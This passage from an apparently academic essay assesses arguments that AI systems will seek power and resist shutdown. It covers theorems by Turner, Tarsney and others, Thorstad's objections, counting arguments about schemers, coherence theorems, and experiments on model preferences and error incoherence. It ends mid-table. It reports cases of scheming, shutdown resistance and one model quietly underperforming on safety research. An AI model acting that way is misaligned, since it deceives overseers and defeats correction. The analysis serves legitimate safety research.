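In the 2008 version of *The Basic AI Drives*, Omohundro listed six drives to expect in goal-driven systems: to improve themselves, be rational, preserve their utility functions, avoid fooling their own measures of success, protect themselves, and acquire resources. The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave instrumental convergence its standard form in 2012. He called something a convergent value if attaining it would make an agent more likely to reach its goal "for a wide range of final goals and a wide range of situations", and inferred that many intelligent agents would probably pursue it. He listed self-preservation, keeping one's goals unchanged, cognitive enhancement, better technology and resources.

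This definition leaves a lot open, including how wide the range is and, as Sharadin points out in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, what it takes to promote a goal. Sceptics such as the AI researcher Yann LeCun also suspected that people were projecting human drives onto machines. Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, answered them with a mathematical model. (The final version appeared in 2021.)

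The model has a finite number of states. In Pac-Man, for example, a state is one arrangement of the maze, the player and the ghosts. The result of an action can depend on chance. Turner and colleagues represent shutdown as a terminal state, which the agent can never leave.

Turner and colleagues keep the rules of the environment fixed and ask what would be optimal under different reward functions, most of which are very different from the usual Pac-Man score. The discount rate γ works like δ in Su's personal assistant example, so a reward *t* steps away is multiplied by γᵗ. When γ is near 0, only the next step matters to the agent's choices. As γ approaches 1, later rewards count nearly as much as immediate ones, and in the limit only the long-run average reward matters.

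Turner and colleagues define power as the ability to achieve a wide range of goals. In symbols, the power of state *s* is

POWER(*s*, γ) = ((1 − γ)/γ) · E[*V*\*(*s*, γ) − *R*(*s*)]

where *V*\*(*s*, γ) is the largest discounted total that any policy can collect starting from *s*, *R*(*s*) is the reward for being in *s* already, and E is the average over a range of reward functions. The formula subtracts *R*(*s*) because the agent has no control over where it starts. The factor in front turns a total into an average per step. Suppose an agent can move to any one of *n* states and stay there, and each state's reward is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. Its power is then *n*/(*n* + 1), which is 1/2 for a dead end and 3/4 for a choice of three.

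In the theorem, "most" refers to a count over relabellings of any given reward function, where each relabelling shuffles which state gets which reward. For example, suppose a patient agent can settle in one of three states, Off, A and B, and the rewards to assign are 3, 2 and 1.

| Off | A | B | Where the agent settles |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 1 | Off |
| 3 | 1 | 2 | Off |
| 2 | 3 | 1 | A |
| 2 | 1 | 3 | B |
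| 1 | 3 | 2 | A |
| 1 | 2 | 3 | B |

Four of the six ways to assign the three rewards to Off, A and B favour staying on. Whatever rewards we start with, at least as many assignments favour staying on as favour Off. If an assignment makes Off the best state, swapping the rewards of Off and A makes A the best. Different assignments remain different after the swap, so at least as many favour A as favour Off, and any that favour B add to the total for staying on.

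The general theorem applies the same swap to larger environments. If the futures available after one action include a relabelled copy of those available after another, then for every reward function, at least as many of its relabellings favour the first action as favour the second. The theorem requires less symmetry when agents are patient. For any given state, most relabellings make it optimal to end up somewhere else. To end up elsewhere, a robot can still pass through the middle of a room, but it has to avoid shutdown because it can't leave that state.

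### One way to be off

In the simplest case, an agent can stay forever in one shutdown state or in any of *k* other states, and all the rewards are drawn independently from the same continuous distribution. A patient agent goes to the state with the highest reward. Each of the *k* + 1 states is equally likely to be that state, so shutdown is best with probability 1/(*k* + 1), whatever the shape of the distribution. This is 10% with nine other states and 0.1% with 999.

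The agent's patience matters. If an agent cares only about the next step and must pass through a waiting state to reach the *k* others, it compares the reward for shutdown with the reward for waiting, so it chooses shutdown half the time, no matter how large *k* is.

Even for patient agents, the choice that gains power is not always the one most likely to be optimal. Turner's explainer, *Seeking Power is Often Convergently Instrumental in MDPs*, gives an example in which the move that leaves the agent with fewer options is optimal about 91% of the time. (An MDP, or Markov decision process, is the kind of model just described.) The theorem covers choices between two branches where one contains a copy of the other, and Turner and colleagues think that such choices are fairly common when actions are irreversible.

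They also qualified the word "most". They conceded in a footnote that some relabellings may be more likely than others in practice, and added in their discussion that designers usually try to specify a good reward function. They expected their main conclusions to extend to suboptimal policies, but left that to future work.

### Thorstad's three objections

Thorstad questions the step in Bostrom's definition from what would help an agent to what the agent will do. If power means the ability to achieve goals, it is nearly true by definition that power would help with many goals. Whether agents would disempower humanity depends on how far they would pursue power. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne compare AI systems with nation-states, which seek power without trying to destroy every competitor, perhaps because they care at least a little about people elsewhere.

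Thorstad first objects that the theorem establishes a different premise from the one in dispute. If a system is already trying to disempower people, its resistance to shutdown explains why they can't turn it off. But a system could resist shutdown for other reasons, such as to save the whales. Turner and colleagues do conjecture that patient optimal agents would gather resources to the detriment of others, but they call this an extrapolation. Thorstad is right that the conjecture doesn't follow from the proof.

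His second objection is that an easy change to the environment reverses the prediction. He replaces the shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of states that the agent can move between freely but never leave. Inside, the agent does something harmless, such as counting sheep. With nine other states, shutdown was best for 10% of reward functions. If 81 dream states replace the shutdown state, the best state is in Dreamland with probability 81/90, or 90%. By the reasoning that predicted resistance to shutdown, most agents would now enter Dreamland.

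A defender could accept this, in which case the danger is easy to remove. More plausibly, the defender could say that an intelligent agent would see that the dream states are all alike and value them about equally. But then the number of states no longer determines what the agent does, and the original argument depended on that number. The argument also depended on how the modeller described shutdown. Anyone can redraw a model so that each state includes a log of everything the agent has done, with the same number of branches after every step. If rewards can depend on the log, every state has the same power and the tendency to avoid shutdown disappears.

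Turner has accepted the point about logs. He replied that people rarely reward entire histories, and that the simple reward functions they do write usually make it useful to stay in operation. That is reasonable, but it depends on which goals people specify, not on a count of all possible goals.

Thorstad calls his third objection the motivational inertness of involution. An involution is a relabelling that swaps pairs of states. An agent that gives Off a reward of 3, A a reward of 2 and B a reward of 1 will switch itself off, and the four relabellings that favour staying on have no influence on it. They could matter only if the agent might easily have ended up with one of the relabelled reward functions. Thorstad imagines choosing between helping an old lady across the street, which he values at 1, and robbing her, which he values at −100. If he could also blackmail or murder her, the share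 of relabellings that favour a crime would rise from a half to three quarters, but he would be no more likely to commit one.

This is the most important of the three objections, because it identifies the missing premise. A person's values come from upbringing and moral learning, not from numbers assigned at random. Whether training shapes an AI system's values as reliably is a factual question. Thorstad thinks that language models already understand morality well enough to make extreme errors unlikely. He told GPT-4o that its only aim was to cure cancer as fast as possible and asked whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up the research. It refused and gave sensible reasons. But a system can give good reasons without acting on them. In OpenAI's tests, GPT-6 Astra did worse work on safety research without saying so, which is a reason not to rely on what a model reports about itself.

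### Agents with random desires

Two philosophers have asked what would follow if an agent's goals were random. Gallow uses ordinary expected utility theory and imagines an agent, Sia, whose desires are chosen at random. He uses "bias" to mean only that Sia is more likely to make a certain choice than if she picked blindly. With ten options, a bias could raise the chance of one of them from 10% to 11%. He finds biases towards leaving less to chance, keeping her desires as they are, and making choices that allow more choices later. He doesn't find that she is more likely than not to promote her own survival.

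The biases can also conflict. Gallow told a reader of his draft that an early action that opens up more choices is favoured because it belongs to more of Sia's possible plans, but disfavoured because it makes the future less predictable. He had no idea which effect would be stronger in a given case. Even the bias towards keeping one's desires is contested. *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, by Helena Ward, Jen Semler and a co-author, argues that instrumental rationality doesn't require agents to preserve their goals.

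Critics objected that Gallow treats Sia's desires about different possible worlds as independent, whereas anyone who values one world will usually value a similar one. Gallow replied that they should say which probability distribution he ought to have used. The critics are probably right about similar worlds, but Gallow's reply is fair too. If desires are correlated in this way, the result depends on which worlds an agent regards as similar, so we can no longer assume ignorance of the agent's desires.

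Tarsney reaches a more favourable conclusion with weaker assumptions. His agent moves through a finite tree of choices and chance events that ends in one of several outcomes. He assumes that the process generating the agent's utilities treats all outcomes alike, rules out no pattern of utilities in advance, and almost never leaves the agent indifferent to everything. He measures an agent's power by the set of lotteries it could bring about, where a lottery assigns a probability to each outcome.

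If one option offers every lottery that another does, and some more, an agent with random preferences is more likely than not to choose it, because the larger set is never worse and sometimes better. If the larger set extends the smaller one in every direction, the agent is practically certain to choose it and would accept some risk to get it. Survival roughly fits this description, because a destroyed agent can no longer affect anything, and a surviving agent could normally get the same lottery as a destroyed one by doing nothing.

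Real options rarely include everything that their rivals offer, because most choices close off some possibilities and open up others. Tarsney therefore allows for relabelled copies, much as Turner and colleagues do, but proves that no ranking by power can cover every pair of options and still predict what random agents will prefer. Suppose there are ten possible outcomes. One option lets the agent eliminate an outcome and leaves the other nine equally likely. The other option raises one outcome of its choice to a 25% chance and gives each of the rest 1/12. These are the best expected utilities that two kinds of agent can achieve:

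| Agent | Eliminate one outcome | Boost one outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Easy to please (nine outcomes worth 1, one worth 0) | 1.00 | 0.92 |
| Hard to please (one outcome worth 1, nine worth 0) | 0.11 | 0.25 |

Which option gives more power depends on the kind of agent choosing. Tarsney's exception is absolute power, the ability to bring about any outcome for certain, which every such agent ranks at least as high as anything else. If future systems have a real chance of near-absolute power, convergence should predict more about them. It may predict little in a world like ours, where even the strongest actors face rivals and suffer heavy losses for grabbing power. Tarsney also points out that one agent's power, in his sense, needn't reduce anyone else's. When several friends order a pizza and each would go along with any suggestion, they all have absolute power over the toppings.

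*The Veto Variable* (Clark, 2026) defends convergence without assuming that goals are drawn at random. Clark argues that early shutdown makes a system less likely to achieve any goal that takes time. Clark adds that a system that valued human welfare would have no reason to destroy people, but could still gain by making them less likely to overrule it. This partly answers Thorstad's point that a power-seeking agent might be benevolent.

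The argument covers only agents that regard their goals as settled, so that a human veto has no value to them as a correction. It also doesn't cover agents with gaps in their preferences, which Thornley's proposal for safe shutdown creates deliberately. Clark accepts that the result shows the direction of an incentive but not its size. On the earlier scale of claim strength, the result establishes a conditional claim and supports a claim about a tendency in systems that meet the conditions.

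### From optimal policies to trained ones

Tarsney's random agent still chooses perfectly, and no trained system does. Turner and Prasad Tadepalli tried to remove the assumption of perfect choice in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022). They consider any decision-making procedure with an adjustable setting, such as a utility function. Roughly, a procedure is retargetable if changing the setting can redirect it from one outcome to another. In one of their examples, the setting is a number from 1 to 6, and the procedure chooses A if the number is 1 and B otherwise. Changing the setting from 1 to any other number changes the choice from A to B, so five of the six settings lead to B. A procedure that chooses A for every setting is not retargetable.

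If B stands for a large set of outcomes, all of which require the agent to stay on, then most settings make the agent stay on. This holds for agents that settle for a good enough result, some agents that choose partly at random, and even agents that minimise expected utility. The theorem therefore can't be dismissed just because real systems are imperfect. But it still concerns only most settings, and someone who wants A can set the number to 1, so we still need to know which setting training arrives at.

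Krakovna and Kramar (2023) take training into account in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*. They define the training-compatible goal set as all the goals consistent with the rewards an agent received in training, and assume that the agent learns one of them. In the video game described earlier, "collect the coin" and "run to the right" both belonged to this set. They then consider the agent in a new situation where it can either shut down or avoid shutdown, and prove that, under some simplifying assumptions, the agent is likely to avoid shutdown.

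This theorem is closer to practice than one about optimal policies, since a developer knows only that the system has learned something that fits the training data. It also suggests a remedy: include many shutdown decisions in training so that fewer goals fit. But the proof needs a probability distribution over the remaining goals, and what an actual network learns is not a random pick among them. A network tends to treat new situations like the old ones it represents as similar, and the theorem doesn't model how that works.

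Some defenders describe how training could actively favour power-seeking. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith considers the objection that humans seek power because evolution selected for it. He replies that the argument never depended on human history, since power is useful for pursuing objectives. He takes more seriously the possibility that it isn't very hard to train systems out of unintended power-seeking if people try, which evolution didn't. In *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022), Ngo and others explain why trying might fail. A system with misaligned goals that expects supervisors to penalise bad behaviour will behave well during training. Its good behaviour earns high reward, which reinforces the goals that led to it.

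That is a causal hypothesis, so researchers can test parts of it, for example by checking whether models behave differently when they believe they are in training. It requires a system that already has goals extending beyond training and understands its situation. Counting possible goals can't show that training creates such a system.

### What Turner now thinks

In May 2023, Turner added a note to his explainer calling his own theorem "correct in its narrow technical claims, and practically irrelevant to alignment". He thought it gave a badly unrealistic picture of what reward functions do. In modern reinforcement learning, reward mainly controls how strongly each experience changes the network, so the optimal policy for a reward function is a poor guide to what training on that reward will produce. He has since written that thinking of systems as reward maximisers misdirected thousands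 of hours of his work.

In an exchange of comments, Ngo warned Turner that results about optimal policies may not apply to trained systems. He pointed out that the optimal human, judged by number of descendants, might be born knowing enormous amounts, but we can't infer from this how real people behave. Turner compared his model to a physicist's spherical cow, a simplification to refine later. Ngo answered that some simplifications describe a different phenomenon. An optimal policy in a small environment is more like a complete list of answers than like skill. Turner later agreed that Ngo had been right.

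Turner still thinks the work on retargetability might apply to real training, although he has worried that publishing it would encourage bad reasoning about utility maximisers. He also hasn't ruled out that AI systems will seek power for themselves. He has argued more recently that people will train systems to finish difficult tasks, that many such tasks involve gaining resources or influence, and that repeated reinforcement may leave a system valuing power for its own sake. A developer can check each step against particular tasks and training records.

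### Counting schemers

In a 2023 report, Carlsmith examined whether training might produce "schemers", systems that behave well in training as part of a plan to gain power later. One of his arguments is that a system that isn't scheming needs a fairly specific goal to earn high reward, while a schemer could have almost any long-term goal, because pretending to be well behaved would help it achieve that goal. By this argument, there are in this sense more possible schemers, so, other things equal, we should expect training to produce one.

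Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope replied in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* (2024) with an argument of the same form that has a false conclusion. In one experiment, researchers trained a network to add two numbers of up to four digits, using 992 examples. There are 100 million possible pairs of numbers and 19,999 possible sums, so roughly 1 followed by 430 million zeros functions fit all 992 examples, and almost all of them give nonsense on the remaining pairs. The network learned to add, but if training picked a function at random, it would have memorised the examples and failed on the other pairs.

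This refutes the general rule that training probably produces whatever most possibilities have in common. Belrose and Pope trace the mistake to the principle of indifference, which assigns equal probability to every possibility when we know of no reason to prefer one.

The main answer is that serious versions of the argument don't count functions. A reply to Turner's post *Many arguments for AI x risk are wrong* makes this point about Evan Hubinger, a researcher who has long warned about deceptive systems. Hubinger says he counts settings of the network's parameters, the adjustable numbers inside it, or weights possible programs by their length, giving shorter ones more probability.

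Counting parameter settings is a much better idea. Many different settings compute the same function, and there is some evidence that training tends to find the functions computed by the most settings. Such a count could be compatible with the success of the addition network, but nobody knows how to do it for schemers. Turner points out that Hubinger himself agrees that we don't understand the space of parameters well enough, and that a count of short programs may have little to do with neural networks.

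Carlsmith's reply moved away from counting. He asked readers to imagine a superintelligent model that understands its training, knows what would follow from gaining power, and earns high reward because it is pursuing some goal. He thinks considerations other than counting bear on which goal that would be, such as which high-reward goal training would reach first. His report put the probability of scheming at about 25% for sufficiently advanced, goal-directed systems. This estimate is a judgement about several uncertain arguments and could not have been calculated as a ratio of numbers of goals.

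The same mistake appears in arguments that AI can't succeed. In *Counting Arguments and AI*, Gyges discusses a 2024 paper in which Iris van Rooij and colleagues claimed to prove that learning human-like intelligence from data is intractable. They reasoned partly that even a fifteen-minute conversation has about 10²⁷⁰ possible situations. Gyges compares this with the creationist argument that a working protein is too improbable to arise by chance. Evolution makes small changes to existing proteins, and the results often work. The proteins that let us see red and green, for example, are about 96% similar. Training likewise improves a network in small steps, and similar situations call for similar responses.

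### When a count gives a probability

Counting arguments do work in some sciences. A physicist can be confident that the air in a room won't all collect in one half, because almost all arrangements spread the molecules out. This inference is sound because collisions shuffle the molecules without favouring particular arrangements, and because measurements of real gases have agreed with such counts for more than a century. Someone who argues by counting possible goals needs similar evidence that training doesn't favour particular ones, or at least a measurement of how much it does.

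A small change to the simplest case shows how much depends on this. Suppose that there are *k* alternatives to shutdown, and that training makes the agent *w* times as likely to rank shutdown highest as to rank any one alternative highest. The probability that it accepts shutdown is *w*/(*w* + *k*). With 999 alternatives:

| Training's preference for shutdown (*w*) | Probability of accepting shutdown |
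|---|---|
| 1 (no preference) | 0.1% |
| 999 | 50% |
| 99,900 | 99% |

Even when bad goals vastly outnumber good ones, it isn't safe to assume that a strongly biased process will land on a bad one. Training the addition network on only 992 examples overcame odds that take hundreds of millions of digits to write out. We can therefore conclude little from the size of *k* without knowing something about *w*.

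Dreamland adds that we need a justified way to decide what counts as one state. Physicists divide up arrangements of molecules using a theory of how molecules move, but we have no comparable theory for deciding whether shutdown is one state or 81. If an argument gives 10% under one reasonable description and 90% under another, we shouldn't adopt either number.

In a few cases, counting goals equally is a fair first guess. If two goals produced identical behaviour throughout training, and we knew nothing about which one networks learn more readily, we might start at 50% for each. But researchers can improve on that guess by training many copies and testing them with the coin moved. The shutdown tests described earlier provide the same kind of evidence. Several models accepted every shutdown request in real developers' sessions, which would be very unlikely if developers had drawn the models'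 goals at random from a space where shutdown is almost never best. Those tests involved low stakes, so we can't infer from them what *w* would be for a system with a serious chance of gaining power.

Tarsney remarks that even a 50% chance that the first superintelligent agent would seek power should worry us. It should, but his theorem gives a probability of 50% or more only for agents with random goals, and he doesn't claim that real agents will have random goals. The theorems do answer LeCun's suspicion, because they show that an agent can resist shutdown without human instincts if shutdown would frustrate its goal. Evolutionary arguments reach a similar prediction without assuming goals, whereas the optimisation argument requires them. Experiments have begun to measure whether trained models have goals stable enough for the optimisation argument to apply.

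## Whether AI systems act like optimisers with stable goals

The theorems about power and shutdown cover agents that pursue a goal consistently. Some theorists expect capable AI systems to do this whatever goals they end up with, because an agent with inconsistent preferences can lose money and get nothing in return, and a capable system would avoid that. Yudkowsky partly relied on this coherence argument in 2021.

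### The money pump

Suppose an agent prefers a banana to an apple, a carrot to a banana and an apple to a carrot. It will pay a penny to swap what it holds for something it prefers. It starts with an apple and 100 pennies.

| Swap | Fruit or vegetable held | Pennies left |
|---|---|---|
| Start | Apple | 100 |
| 1 | Banana | 99 |
| 2 | Carrot | 98 |
| 3 | Apple | 97 |

Suppose an agent with circular preferences has an apple and 100 pennies, and pays a dealer a penny for each swap to something it prefers. After three swaps it has the apple again and 97 pennies. After 99 swaps it has the apple and one penny. Philosophers call this a money pump. Arbital's *Coherence theorems* repeats a version by Omohundro, in which someone prefers San Francisco to San Jose, Oakland to San Francisco and San Jose to Oakland, and wastes a lot of money on taxis between them.

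The philosopher Adam Bales sets out the argument carefully in *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?* (2023). It uses a theorem that John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern published in the 1940s, which puts four conditions on an agent's preferences:

- Completeness: given any two options, the agent prefers one or is exactly indifferent between them.
- Transitivity: if it prefers A to B and B to C, it prefers A to C.
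- Independence: if it prefers A to B, it also prefers a coin toss between A and C to a coin toss between B and C.
- Continuity: if it prefers A to B and B to C, it will give up B for a gamble between A and C when the chance of A is high enough, and keep B when the chance of C is high enough.

An agent that meets all four conditions acts as if it maximised expected utility. It doesn't have to calculate anything, because the theorem is only about its choices. The coherence argument adds two premises. The first is that an agent that violates any of the conditions is open to a money pump, as the fruit trader is because it violates transitivity. The second is that capable AI systems won't be open to one. Bales rejects both premises. He also thinks the conclusion, that capable AI systems will act as if they maximised expected utility, would predict almost nothing by itself.

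### Conditions that no money pump enforces

Nobody has found a money pump for agents that violate continuity. An agent that refuses to accept any chance of C, however small, will pay a penny to avoid a 10% chance of it and another penny to avoid a chance of one in a billion. That is strange, but each penny reduces the agent's chance of C, so it never suffers a guaranteed loss. Bales suggests that an AI system which regarded the suffering of infinitely many people as infinitely bad might behave this way.

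Completeness is harder to do without. Thornley, who proved the shutdown theorem, argues in *There are no coherence theorems* (2023) that an agent can lack a preference between two things without being indifferent. Someone might be unable to choose between a Fabergé egg and a long-lost wedding album, for example. If they were indifferent, adding a dollar to the egg would make them prefer the egg. For most people it wouldn't, so they have what Thornley calls a preferential gap.

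A dealer could exploit this gap, but nothing in the person's preferences forces them to let it happen. They might swap the egg and a dollar for the album, then swap the album for the egg alone, and end up a dollar poorer. Thornley proposes that such agents never choose anything worse than an option they have already turned down. Someone who follows this rule can take the album but will then refuse the egg alone. Thornley shows that the rule never requires the agent to act against its preferences, as long as its strict preferences are transitive, it knows which trades are coming and it can plan ahead. The agent is therefore safe from money pumps of this kind, although it doesn't maximise expected utility.

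Thornley also checked the theorems that writers on AI usually cite. None of them shows that an agent must either maximise expected utility or follow a strategy that some alternative beats. The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem doesn't mention such strategies. The Complete Class Theorem does, but it assumes that preferences are complete and transitive.

Some critics thought the title was wrong. They use "coherence theorem" more loosely, for any of the many results showing that agents who avoid harming themselves in one sense must be consistent in another. This is mostly a dispute about a word, but Bales has a better reply. He wants only to predict what AI systems will do, so he defines preferences as dispositions to choose, and he suspects that the money pump for completeness works on this definition. Someone who has taken the album and refuses the egg alone behaves much like someone who prefers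 the album. The choice of definition matters most for Thornley's shutdown proposal, which depends on training agents to have preferential gaps.

### Any behaviour maximises something

In 2018 the AI researcher Rohin Shah raised a more basic objection in *Coherence arguments do not imply goal-directed behavior*. Every possible behaviour maximises some utility function, so you can't predict what a system will do just from knowing that it maximises one. For example, a robot that only twitches maximises a utility function that counts its twitches.

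Bales uses this to defend the fruit trader. Suppose that the trader doesn't value apples, bananas and carrots as such, but cares about having a banana at time 1, a carrot at time 2 and an apple at time 3. Three pennies was then a fair price for getting what it wanted at each step. Anyone who claims that the trader made a mistake has to assume that it doesn't care about variety.

John Wentworth and David Lorell make a similar assumption explicit in *A simple toy coherence theorem* (2024). Their agent moves through a world without chance events and cares only about the state of the world at a final time. In this setting, a liking for variety can't explain the trader's swaps. The trader ends with an apple and 97 pennies when it could have kept the apple and all 100, so its swaps make sense only if it wants to be poorer or doesn't care how much money it has. Coherence therefore rules out some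 behaviour once we assume that a system cares about results at a later time. However, the coherence argument was supposed to show, rather than assume, that capable systems would be goal-directed in roughly this way. Shah has accepted that "maximises expected utility" is a substantive claim if we also know what a system would have done in other situations. He still thinks that coherence arguments don't imply any danger from AI without further assumptions about the world or about which utility functions are likely.

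In *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, Grace (2021) defends the weaker conclusion that inconsistent agents face some pressure to become more consistent. This conclusion leaves open how strong the pressure is.

### What consistency is worth

Bales gives several reasons to think that the pressure towards consistent preferences may be fairly weak. Companies compete fiercely, yet their boards usually vote by majority, which can produce circular preferences even if every member is perfectly consistent. For example, if Alice prefers Z to X to Y, Bob prefers X to Y to Z, and Carol prefers Y to Z to X, then the board prefers X to Y, Y to Z, and Z to X, each by two votes to one. If this cost companies much, they would probably have stopped voting by majority.

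An agent with circular preferences loses money to a money pump only if somebody knows about those preferences and can exploit them. People who take advantage of others usually use false information, economic power or threats, and consistent preferences don't protect against any of these. A developer who wants an AI system to keep its users' money safe might do better to teach it about fraud than to remove every cycle from its preferences. Consistency also takes computing power, since calculating expected utility over a detailed description of the world is intractable.

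Bales concludes that pressure against exploitation will push AI systems towards behaving more like expected utility maximisers than they otherwise would, especially in situations they often meet or where exploitation is a real danger. The taxi example is one such situation, because an agent that goes round in circles wastes effort even when nobody is trying to cheat it, and training on long tasks should discourage that. Bales's claim is modest and plausible, but it doesn't specify which goals the systems will have. He suggests that researchers may learn more by studying which goals AI systems are likely to develop than by refining the mathematics.

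### Testing models' choices

To test how consistent existing systems are, Mazeika and colleagues (*Utility Engineering*, 2025) asked language models to choose between outcomes in a wide range of scenarios and checked whether a single utility function could explain each model's choices. The fit was better for more capable models. The paper concludes that language models develop increasingly coherent value systems as they grow, and that changing a model's outward behaviour may not be enough to steer it.

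This experiment is the most direct evidence for the bridging assumption, but it measures stated preferences. A model that had learned how a sensible person ranks outcomes would also give consistent answers, and more capable models are better at learning such things. The experiment doesn't show that the model would act to bring about the outcomes it ranks highly.

Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, found much less consistency when they examined surveys meant to show which cultures' values a model shares. They tested whether the results stay the same when the survey's design changes, whether agreement with a culture on a few issues predicts agreement on others, and whether prompts can reliably make a model represent a particular culture. The models did poorly on all three. Their answers changed with how the researchers presented the questions, which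 suggests that some supposed values were products of the survey.

Both findings could be right. A model might prefer saving a life to receiving ten dollars however the question is worded, and still change its answer about deference to managers when the order of the options is reversed. To check this, researchers need to measure the strength of a preference as well as its direction.

Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, tested twelve models that answered without extended reasoning. Each model chose between two investment portfolios by replying with a single letter. The portfolios had expected returns between 2% and 18% and standard deviations, a measure of risk, between 10% and 55%. For the seven models with public weights, they read the models' internal scores for each letter. For the other five, they estimated the probabilities from the models'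 outputs. They also presented every pair in both orders to cancel out any preference for the option listed first.

All twelve models passed the easiest test, ranking a portfolio with higher returns and lower risk above the alternative every time. Results on the other tests varied a good deal. A perfect score in each column below is 1.

| Model | Rankings contain no cycles | Adding a worse option changes nothing | Identical options get equal treatment |
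|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 0.857 | 0.498 | 0.072 |
| Claude 4.6 Sonnet | 1.000 | 0.503 | 0.000 |
| GPT-4o | 1.000 | 0.301 | 0.009 |
| Gemma 4 (31B) | 0.968 | 0.122 | 0.000 |
| Llama 3.1 (8B) | 0.994 | 0.920 | 0.836 |

The models' preferences rarely formed cycles. Even Claude 4.5 Haiku, which had the lowest score of the twelve, was consistent in about six of every seven sets of three portfolios that could have revealed a cycle. The strength of the models' preferences was much less stable. If an agent has a settled utility for each of two portfolios, adding a third that is worse than both should not change how strongly it prefers one to the other. Gemma 4's score of 0.122 corresponds to a shift in the odds by a factor of about 15, and Llama 3.1's score of 0.920 to a factor of about 1.2.

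When the two portfolios were identical, several models chose almost entirely by position. Buchanan and Foster consider this harmless because the user gets the same portfolio either way. However, a dealer who controlled the order of the options might be able to sell such a model something slightly worse than what it already had, a possibility they did not test.

Within these limits, the models have measurable preferences. Buchanan and Foster assume that a model values a portfolio at *μ* − *β*(*σ*² + *μ*²), where *μ* is the expected return, *σ* is the standard deviation and *β* measures dislike of risk. They estimate *β* at about 0.003 for Qwen 3 (14B) and 0.011 for Ministral 3. Suppose each model must choose between a portfolio with a 10% expected return and a 30% standard deviation, and one with a 5% expected return and a 10% standard deviation. The formula gives values of 7.0 and 4.6 for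 Qwen, so it should choose the riskier portfolio. For Ministral the values are −1.0 and 3.6, so it should choose the safer one.

Buchanan and Foster then fine-tuned Llama 3.1 (8B) towards two target levels of risk aversion, and its choices matched both targets closely. Consistent preferences can therefore be easy for a developer to replace. Bostrom and Omohundro expect agents to protect their goals from modification, but this experiment can't show whether a model would, because the model had no means of resisting. The experiment also covers only one kind of question, and the models' training data probably contains a lot of advice on it.

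### Random failures and systematic ones

An agent that pursues the wrong goal should go wrong in the same direction again and again. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, used this idea to measure how far real failures look like the pursuit of a wrong goal. They gave a model the same task at least 30 times and split its errors into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is how far the model's average answer is from the right one. Variance is how much its answers differ from one attempt to the next. Error-incoherence is variance divided by total error, so it is 0 if the model always makes the same mistake and approaches 1 if its mistakes are almost entirely random.

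Three versions of the formula gave similar results. The version based on the Brier score, which uses squared differences, works out as follows for a multiple-choice question whose right answer is A.

| The model's answers | Bias² | Variance | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always B | 2 | 0 | 0% |
| A, B, C and D equally often | 0.75 | 0.75 | 50% |
| A 90% of the time, otherwise B | 0.02 | 0.18 | 90% |

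The tests included difficult science questions, general knowledge, repairs to real software, and questions about AI safety. The main models were Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen 3 family, which were current in the summer of 2025. In every setting, errors became more incoherent as models reasoned for longer or took more actions. Harder questions take longer, so Hägele and colleagues also compared attempts at the same question. Attempts longer than the median had about the same accuracy as shorter ones, but their errors were considerably more incoherent. Telling models to use a larger reasoning budget made errors slightly less incoherent for all of them except Sonnet 4.

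The effect of scale depended on the experiment. Larger Qwen 3 models made more coherent errors than smaller ones on easy questions, but on the hardest questions their errors were about as incoherent or slightly more so. Hägele and colleagues also trained small networks to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical function. As the networks grew, bias fell much faster than variance, so they learned the correct target sooner than they learned to reach it reliably. Hägele and colleagues infer that future failures may look more like industrial accidents than like the steady pursuit of a wrong goal.

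A critic who posts as RobertM disputes this in *Anthropic’s “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case*, arguing that the measure has little to do with incoherence in the ordinary sense. The last row of the table supports him, since a model that is right nine times out of ten gets a much higher incoherence score than one that guesses at random. A system that makes very few errors can still be "incoherent" if those errors are scattered. RobertM also thinks the results on scale lean towards the opposite conclusion. In another model family, Gemma 3, larger models' errors were more coherent on four of the five groups of questions.

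RobertM also criticises the paper's theoretical argument that optimisers are a vanishingly small fraction of possible dynamical systems, so nobody should expect AI to become one without considerable effort. He points out that systems which produce grammatical English are just as rare, and training produces those. Counting arguments about goals contain the same mistake. A co-author replied under his post that this was the point, because every useful property takes work, and it is unclear whether training will make a system a reliable optimiser before giving it the right aim. That is a fair question, but the rarity of optimisers doesn't help to answer it.

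Hägele and his colleagues conceded that the word "coherence" had confused people, and one of them suggested the more precise name "cross-sample error-consistency". Their revised summary describes the relationship between coherence and intelligence as inconsistent, and the effect of longer reasoning as their most robust finding. *Another short critique of the Anthropic hot mess paper* also challenges their explanation of that finding. For many questions, a short argument may be able to support only one or two answers, while a long argument can support several. Longer attempts would then vary more because of the questions, whichever model answered them.

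The correlation with length has held up, although its cause is unknown. It is also limited evidence about hidden goals, because bias is defined only relative to a right answer that the testers already know. A system that behaved well during tests in order to gain power later would make no errors in those tests for the method to classify. Hägele and colleagues also warn that bias would come to dominate if developers trained a capable system on a badly specified objective.

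Some failures in newer models are systematic. GPT-6 Astra's weaker work on safety research is an example, because the gap appeared on average across many separate runs.

### One model at sixteen points in training

The strongest reason to expect models to act like optimisers is that developers train them by reinforcement learning, which rewards results. Alparslan, Tanwisuth and Petterson (2026), in *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR*, followed OLMo-3-7B-Think through reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). In RLVR, a program checks the model's work, for instance by running its code. The model's developers have released versions saved at many points during training.

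Alparslan and colleagues gave 16 of these versions the same 76 tasks from InstrumentalEval, a benchmark that covers behaviour such as evading shutdown, self-copying and pretending to be aligned. GPT-4o scored each response from 0 to 1 for how strongly it showed the behaviour, and responses that scored at least 0.5 counted as showing it.

| Stage of training | Responses showing instrumental behaviour | 95% confidence interval |
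|---|---|---|
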